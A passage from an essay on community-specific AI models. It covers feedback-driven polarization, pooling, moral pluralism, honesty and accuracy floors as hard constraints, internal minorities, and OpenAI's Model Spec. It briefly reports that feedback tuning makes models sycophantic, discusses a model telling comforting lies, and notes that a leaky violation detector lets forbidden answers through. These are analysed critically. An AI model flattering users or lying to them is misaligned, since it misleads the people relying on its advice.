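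If both loops operated, opinions would narrow within each community while the communities' models moved apart. Members who disliked their model's answers might also leave, and the model would then stop learning from them. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) proves that models can get stuck this way. In its setting, some users choose out of habit or loyalty and others choose whichever model serves them best. If habit decides at least half the choices, a model can end up serving its own users well and everyone else arbitrarily badly, even when a single model could have served everyone well.

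### What pooling would erase

Separation can benefit users. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) reports that when people choose among services that keep retraining on their own users, every stable outcome divides the population among the services. This can serve people better than retraining one service for everyone. A pool of community models exists to preserve differences between communities, so the developer's task is to keep the differences that members endorse and prevent those that feedback creates by accident.

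Pooling feedback brings the models closer together both where the communities agree and where their values conflict. Törnberg and colleagues tested it with a smaller Qwen model, using one run per setting. With fully separate feedback, the two copies of the model disagreed on 31.9% of questions. Disagreement fell to 16.9% when half of the feedback came from the general population, and to 3.8% when all of it did. The remaining disagreement is probably due to chance, because both copies were then learning from the same population. Full pooling would therefore preserve common ground, but the two communities would get nearly the same advice about ventilators. Someone would also have to decide whose preferences define the shared target, as Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge.

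The method of pooling matters too. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, tuning on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than tuning on the majority vote. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as using them individually, so a developer can pool feedback without discarding the minority's ratings.

Users may lose little from pooling in ordinary conversations. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back 530 people who had rated models for PRISM two years earlier. Participants compared opening replies from four models without knowing which was which. They chose the model tuned to their own past ratings 31.8% of the time, the model tuned on everyone's ratings 28.5%, an untuned model 22.0%, and a model with a description of the user in its prompt 17.7%. But, like a low conflict rate, this average may hide the few questions on which communities disagree most.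 Tuning on feedback also made both tuned models more sycophantic, so models can still learn to flatter users even when pooling keeps them from drifting apart.

A more selective approach would pool feedback about accuracy and clarity but keep feedback about values separate. Nobody has tested this on community models, and it would require sorting the two kinds, since a thumbs-down doesn't show whether the user objected to a fact or a moral view. Community models could also learn from one another's answers to factual questions. Narang and colleagues tried something similar with small models that predicted whether people in Alabama had jobs. One model that learned only from its own users was right about 60% of the time across the whole population. When it also learned from competing models' predictions, its accuracy rose to about 78%, close to that of a model trained on everyone's data.

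Another option is a single model that learns from everyone's feedback but is told which group each user belongs to. Törnberg and colleagues trained three models once each this way. Telling Mistral that the user was a Democrat or a Republican changed its answer on 19–24% of new questions, but changed Qwen's on only 3–4%. This approach can preserve differences between groups, but it hides them inside one system, as the sycophantic assistants in the audits do.

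Regularizing towards a shared baseline has the same drawback as pooling, because it pulls every community's model towards the same center. A developer could instead keep each community's model close to a version its own members have approved. Feedback could then improve the model's style and correct its mistakes without moving it far from the community's stated values.

An approved version can become outdated, however. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that keeps drawing its user back towards an old picture of their values. If circumstances change at a steady rate, the user's values fall behind by

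lag = change per step × (a + r) / (r × w)

where a is the strength of the assistant's pull, r is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and w is how quickly the user adapts to new circumstances. With a and r at 0.1 and w at 0.05, the lag is 40 steps' worth of change, compared with 20 for someone whom the assistant doesn't influence. If r falls to 0.01, the lag grows to 220. Users may not notice, because they judge the assistant by how well it agrees with them, and both can be out of date together.

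These equations assume that circumstances determine which values are best. The first community would say this is untrue of its belief that a life is not theirs to end. People's wishes may also change slowly. In PRISM-X, 92% of participants agreed that their two-year-old statements about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences, although this did not test their moral beliefs. Asking members to review their model regularly would keep it current, much as Freedman proposes recruiting new jurors for a jury of reward models.

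A developer that runs the whole pool can take all these steps alone, because it controls what every model learns from. Competing companies would have to coordinate. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference datasets and independent audits, but companies may resist because they want to protect their data and please their existing users.

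## Which community values a system should refuse to serve

A community can approve a model that a developer should not offer, such as one that tells parents to beat disobedient children. Keeping the model close to its approved version would preserve advice that harms children, who had no say in approving it. The developer therefore has to refuse some values that a community sincerely holds, and needs a better reason than disliking them.

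### Three claims about moral disagreement

Arguments about this often run three claims together:

- People disagree about values. Surveys can confirm this, but they can't show who is right.
- There are several genuine values, and they can conflict, so nobody can fully honor all of them. Philosophers call this value pluralism, and Isaiah Berlin was its best-known defender.
- Right and wrong are relative to a community, so the same act can be right in one community and wrong in another. This is moral relativism.

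Disagreement proves neither pluralism nor relativism. The two communities disagree about ventilators, but one of them may be mistaken. A pluralist might think that protecting life and preventing suffering both matter, and that the woman at the bedside will lose something of value whatever she decides. This view differs from relativism because it holds that both values matter in both communities, even if one community neglects one of them. A pluralist can also believe that torturing a child for fun is wrong everywhere.

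Relativism is a poor basis for community models. Bernard Williams, in *Morality* (1972), criticized people who argue that "right" only means "right for a given society" and conclude that nobody should interfere with another society's values. Their conclusion is a rule for every society, but their premise only allows rules that are right for a particular society. If a developer's own society believed in spreading its values, a relativist would have to accept that imposing them was right for that developer.

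### An argument from fair treatment

The case for community models can do without pluralism and relativism. It needs only the fact of disagreement and a principle of fair treatment:

1. People disagree about questions such as life support, even when they know the same facts and have thought carefully.
2. A company that serves all of them should not build one side's answer into everyone's assistant unless it can justify this to the people who reject that answer.
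3. When a question is private, different people can receive different answers.
4. The company should therefore let people get advice based on values they accept.

Someone can accept this argument and still believe the other community is wrong about ventilators, just as people support freedom of worship for religions they think are false.

However, this conclusion is too strong, because a single model that explains the whole range of views to everyone also treats people fairly. Community models are acceptable under this argument, but to justify preferring them, a developer also has to argue that many people want guidance from within their own tradition, which a list of positions doesn't provide.

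Fair treatment is also a moral principle, so it isn't neutral. A member of the first community may believe that switching off the ventilator is killing, and that the father's life matters more than being fair to the daughter. A defender of the argument can only reply that people who disagree this deeply still need terms on which to live together, which is reasonable but not neutral either.

The assumption that the question is private is the hardest part to defend. The father didn't choose the model, and whether he lives may depend on its advice. If the company must treat his daughter in ways it can justify to her, it owes him the same. A community model may explain why the community's members would continue medical treatment, but it shouldn't advise her to hide instructions he left with his doctor. Fair treatment is the reason for offering community models, so a community cannot appeal to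 it to get a model that helps it treat other people unfairly.

### Who should set the limits

Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), argues that developers need principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse as fair, and don't need to discover the true moral theory. Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles: looking for values that many traditions share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society; and using democratic procedures such as voting. This approach gives a minority a reason to accept limits it didn't choose. But shared principles can be too vague to settle a case. For example, two communities may both support a right to life and still disagree about whether it requires a ventilator.

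*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes aligning a system with norms for its role instead of with preferences. The people the system affects would negotiate those norms. A hospital chaplain may advise the woman from within her faith, while a nurse on the same ward should not press a religious view on her. A community model could follow the chaplain's norms, and the hospital's own assistant could follow the nurse's. This explains why the same advice can be acceptable in one role and not in another, but the norms depend on who negotiates them and what those people want.

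Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues develop the decentralized position in *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt* (2025). They reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics, and propose that communities adapt systems to local norms under many overlapping authorities. A mistake by one authority would then not bind everyone. Churches, courts and hospital ethics committees already divide authority this way. But a child whose local authorities approve of beatings needs another authority that can overrule them, so decentralization doesn't remove the need for a limit that applies to every community.

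Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, in *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), divide control over a model's behaviour between three levels. Governments set restrictions that nobody can remove, providers add their own rules, and users tailor the model within both. This makes it clear who decides what, but it relies on governments to set good restrictions, and minorities need protection from some laws.

### Putting the floor first

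Most supporters of pluralism accept some limits, but Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that these supporters treat the limits as secondary. They write that developers could train a model to share the values of a devout traditionalist or a degrowth environmentalist, but should not. They want developers to start with limits that apply to every community's model.

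Their floor requires a model to solve the user's problem competently while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Above it, they let models adapt freely to local language, manners and conventions. Models can also adapt their recommendations where people weigh legitimate values differently, such as individual independence and duty to family.

The main argument for this order is that sincere, widespread values can do great harm. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2–14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults worldwide think a proper upbringing requires physical punishment. A model tuned to those adults' values would recommend physical punishment. Their evidence on bribery is weaker. They report that 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but people can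 believe this without approving of bribery.

Honesty is a limit in this scheme, not a goal to balance against others, because a model that only pursued good outcomes would learn to tell kind lies. To ease the woman's grief, it might assure her that her father had felt no pain, without knowing whether this was true. Kazeev and Phan argue that the model should have the same freedom as an honest clinician, who chooses what to emphasize and when, but doesn't make things up.

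They also consider laws that conflict with honesty. If a law requires a model to leave something out, they think developers should read the law as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission when they can. If a law requires a model to state a falsehood, refusing to discuss the subject may avoid the problem. If the law also forbids refusing, the developer has to obey or leave the market.

In the ventilator case, the floor would permit either community's advice, since no outside standard shows which is right. The floor would still forbid a claim that patients like the father often recover.

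But the floor excludes less than its supporters want. They count more than 130 jurisdictions where parents may lawfully hit their children at home. A model could describe the harms accurately and still recommend hitting to a parent who values obedience more than avoiding those harms. Gender roles cause a similar problem. The paper permits a value if no external standard makes one side correct and both sides are compatible with the floor. It says gender roles have no such standard, yet counts them among the values to exclude. Accuracy can rule out the claim that women are less intelligent than men, but not the belief that wives should obey their husbands.

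Kazeev and Phan say that safety limits on lawful but harmful outputs would remain, but they don't derive those limits from the floor. A floor that protects children and wives needs a moral principle about how people may treat one another, and fair treatment is a plausible one.

### Whether a floor imposes its authors' values

Adding a moral principle strengthens the old objection that whoever sets the minimum standards imposes their own values on everyone else. A company in California would be deciding what a model may tell a family in Cairo. Even without the moral principle, critics could describe accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness as Western values presented as universal.

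No option is neutral. A developer who gives every community what it asks for sides with parents who hit their children, and against those children. Some imposition of values is therefore unavoidable, but that doesn't justify any particular limit on which values a system will serve.

Kazeev and Phan reply that their standards, unlike preferences, can be checked against something outside anyone's opinion. Accuracy can be checked against reality, and competence against results. This argument works well for the father's chances of recovery, because doctors from both communities would count the same survivors. It works less well for lawfulness, which they define as the predictable and impersonal application of rules. Researchers can measure how predictable a legal system is, but ranking predictability above loyalty to relatives is still a value judgment. Kazeev and Phan concede that a commitment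 to external standards itself belongs to a tradition.

Their better argument is that people need accuracy and honesty for almost any purpose. The first community needs to know the true odds of recovery as much as the second does, since its members may need to plan for years of care. However, honest answers would defeat the purpose of a leader who wants members never to hear about assisted dying. In that case the floor is not neutral, because it favors the members who ask over the leader.

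A fair procedure could make the imposition easier to accept. Kazeev and Phan propose publishing each version of the floor with its reasons and letting affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They do not think majority support makes a norm correct, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. But the right to challenge the floor gives communities little power if the company can dismiss every challenge.

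These replies justify a short floor better than a long one. A mistaken rule in the floor affects every community, while a mistake in one community's model affects fewer people and leaves other models available for comparison. A developer should therefore be able to name a false claim that each rule prevents or the people it protects.

### Dissenters and the right to switch models

Some of the people who need protection belong to the community itself. Political philosophers call them internal minorities, and have long debated how far a state should let cultural and religious groups run their own affairs. Developers face much the same question when they decide which of a community's values a system should serve.

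Susan Moller Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), argues that special rights for cultural groups can strengthen men's control over women, because many of the customs that groups want to protect concern marriage, children and the home. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), Chandran Kukathas starts from freedom of association and argues that a group may live by illiberal rules if its members are free to leave and the wider society is open to them. Leslie Green, in *Internal Minorities and Their Rights* (1994), doubts that freedom to leave is enough, because leaving a religion or a culture can be so painful that staying doesn't show consent to how the group treats its members.

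Community models make one kind of exit much easier. A woman who would lose her family by leaving her church can still consult a secular model in private. This supports Kukathas's position, but only if she can switch models without her community finding out and her current model doesn't hide the alternatives.

Some users can't switch models, such as a child whose parents chose the model or a patient in a hospital that provides only one. Switching also protects people only from advice they would have received themselves. If a father asks his community's model whether to force his daughter to marry, switching her own model doesn't protect her, so the floor has to forbid every model from advising forced marriage.

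A dissenter may also want to stay in the community. The woman at the bedside might share her community's faith but believe that it allows doctors to stop treatment. A secular model's answers could match her conclusion but leave out the religious reasons that matter to her. Religious traditions allow such views. Catholic teaching, for example, opposes euthanasia but accepts withdrawing treatment that is out of proportion to its expected benefit. She would benefit more from a community model whose answers included such distinctions and the points on which members disagree than from a right to use someone else's model.

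### Who may speak for a community

Leaders know a community's doctrine and often have authority among its members. But Okin warns that leaders tend to be older men, and wants young women in particular to take part in negotiations over group rights. A developer who asks only leaders to approve a model may give one faction control over what everyone else hears.

Surveying members helps, but the overall result can hide disagreement between groups. Suppose a community has equal numbers of men and women, and 20% of the men and 60% of the women think a wife may take a job without her husband's permission. Overall support is 40%, so a model that gives the majority's answer would contradict most of the women. Reporting results by sex and age would reveal such disagreements. The developer could then have the model describe both views, regardless of how much weight the developer gives each group.

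People outside the community may also have a claim. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines legitimate stakeholders as groups whose welfare, rights, authority or responsibilities a system's decision materially affects. This definition is better for deciding who may object than who may speak for the community. Members should decide how their model describes their beliefs, since outsiders could otherwise change how it describes a religion they dislike. But anyone affected by the model's advice should be able to challenge it. The father has a strong claim to do so, whether or not he belongs to his daughter's community.

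### Building the floor as a constraint

If a developer added the floor to a blend or a target reward as one more weighted goal, a community's enthusiasm for an answer could outweigh a serious violation. The table gives invented scores for three answers to the woman's question. In the weighted totals, accuracy counts for 10% or 20% and the community's score for the rest.

| | Community's score | Accuracy | Total, accuracy 10% | Total, accuracy 20% |
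|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, because patients like him often recover | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.885 | 0.82 |
| Continue, although doctors expect no recovery | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.815 | 0.83 |
| Ask the care team | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

With a weight of 10%, the false answer wins. Raising the weight to 20% fixes this, but only just. If the community scored the accurate advice at 0.75 instead of 0.80, the false answer would win again. A constraint works differently:

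choose the answer with the highest community score among those with accuracy ≥ 0.9

The system can no longer choose the false answer, however much the community likes it. If the accurate advice were unavailable too, the system would fall back on suggesting the care team. Kazeev and Phan likewise treat refusal as the last resort, because it satisfies every constraint but doesn't help the user.

Bao and colleagues object to weighted sums for the same reason, and add that no set of weights would select some of the best available trade-offs. They recommend applying hard limits on safety, legality and privacy before optimizing anything else. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related point that keeping objectives separate may produce behavior that is difficult or impossible to get with a single score.

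*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a position paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies this distinction to systems that serve many kinds of users, separating objectives that a system may trade off from constraints that it may not. The paper proposes that training produce reusable representations of objectives and safety, and that developers control the balance at inference time. In a pool of community models, the weights on communities could then change from user to user while the constraints stayed the same.

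Applying the constraint to a blend means multiplying each answer's probability by 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, then rescaling. For a linear mixture, it matters whether filtering happens before or after mixing, as the earlier hospital example showed. Filtering the finished mixture reduces the influence of a community whose favorite answer is forbidden. Filtering each model first lets that community keep its full weight among the permitted answers. This seems fairer, because a community shouldn't lose its say on everything else for holding one unacceptable view.

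The limit on violations has to apply to each answer, and developers should check compliance separately for each community. Methods for safe reinforcement learning often limit the average rate of violations instead. If a community makes up 1% of users, its model could violate the floor in every answer without breaking an overall limit of 1%.

Even then, a constraint is only as reliable as the program that detects violations. Suppose the detector has a 5% chance of missing each bad answer, independently of the others. If a system generates 20 bad answers, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. If the community's reward model scores bad answers highest, the system will then choose one that got through. This risk grows with the number of candidates, so a system that chooses the highest-scoring of many answers needs a better detector than one that writes a single answer.

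Some safety rules should depend on who is using the model. A palliative care team, for example, may need exact drug doses that a children's app should withhold. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) treats some safety requirements as specific to users and adapts the model to them at inference time. A developer can let such rules vary while keeping a few that no community or customer can change.

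### What OpenAI allows users and developers to change

OpenAI already divides its rules in this way. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, gives each rule a level of authority. The table shows who could change the rules at each level in the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Who could change or override a rule |
|---|---|
| Root | No message from OpenAI, developers or users |
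| System | OpenAI, through its own messages to the model |
| Developer | Developers, by explicit instruction |
| User | Users or developers, by explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Users or developers, even implicitly through context |

The 2025 document also listed red lines, including a ban on helping with persecution, mass surveillance, terrorism and child abuse. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, personalization could not override any rule above the guideline level. OpenAI encouraged outside developers to follow the same principle but did not require it, so a community that built its own product on OpenAI's models had more freedom than a user who customized ChatGPT.

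In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, including minimizing harm and facilitating human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the levels of authority fundamentally the same. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

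The new version has a rule that bears directly on choosing between community models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they want to hear. The woman could ask for advice from her religious tradition and get it. A system that guessed her religion from old conversations and gave her that tradition's answer without telling her would go against the spirit of the rule.

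A passage that Mowshowitz quotes supports the same practice for a different reason. The model may raise considerations that help a user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. It should therefore still ask her, even if it can guess her values accurately.

OpenAI's red lines prohibit persecution and violence, which Kazeev and Phan's standards of accuracy, competence and honesty do not clearly rule out. But they do not settle the hardest cases. For example, they ban child abuse, but communities disagree about whether smacking a child is abuse. OpenAI also writes the root rules itself. It has asked the public where they disagree with the new balance, but this does not give communities a vote. Constantin adds that, by OpenAI's own account, its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so they may allow uses it forbids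 or refuse uses it permits.

### Showing several views side by side

A developer can show users several perspectives and so have less need to choose one for them. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, review research on interfaces that present several personas at once, either side by side or behind controls that show and hide them. They argue that a single confident voice discourages people from thinking a problem through, narrows their political views and reduces cultural differences. Several voices would leave users to compare the answers themselves.

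Such an interface could show the woman at the bedside advice from her own tradition, a dissenting view from within it, and advice from the other community. She wouldn't have to look for another model to learn that members of her own faith disagree. This protects dissenters better than a right to switch models, because they don't need to know in advance that an alternative exists.

However, the personas usually come from one underlying model, so they may reflect stereotypes of communities instead of their members' views. Ghosh and colleagues also cite evidence from 2024 that models drift from an assigned persona within about eight turns of conversation. Community models could supply better-tested views, but they would cost more.

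A system that presents several communities' views still needs to refuse some of them. A panel that placed advice to beat children beside advice against it would present both as reasonable options. The panels should also give the same medical facts and differ only over what the woman should do.

The system also has to recognize when a question calls for more than one answer. Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 invented prompts involving conflicting goals, missing information or disagreement among the people affected. Only 13.7% of the responses handled the difficulty suitably, or 27.2% counting partial successes. The prompts were a demonstration, not a representative sample, but the results suggest that models often give one ordinary answer where a different process would be better.

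It is still unclear whether users would benefit. Ghosh and colleagues note that researchers mostly evaluate pluralistic systems with automated scores or expert judgments rather than by studying how people use them. Someone with days to decide on her father's care might welcome three thoughtful views, but if she had only an hour, she might find them a burden and prefer one clear answer from the tradition she trusts, with the others a click away.
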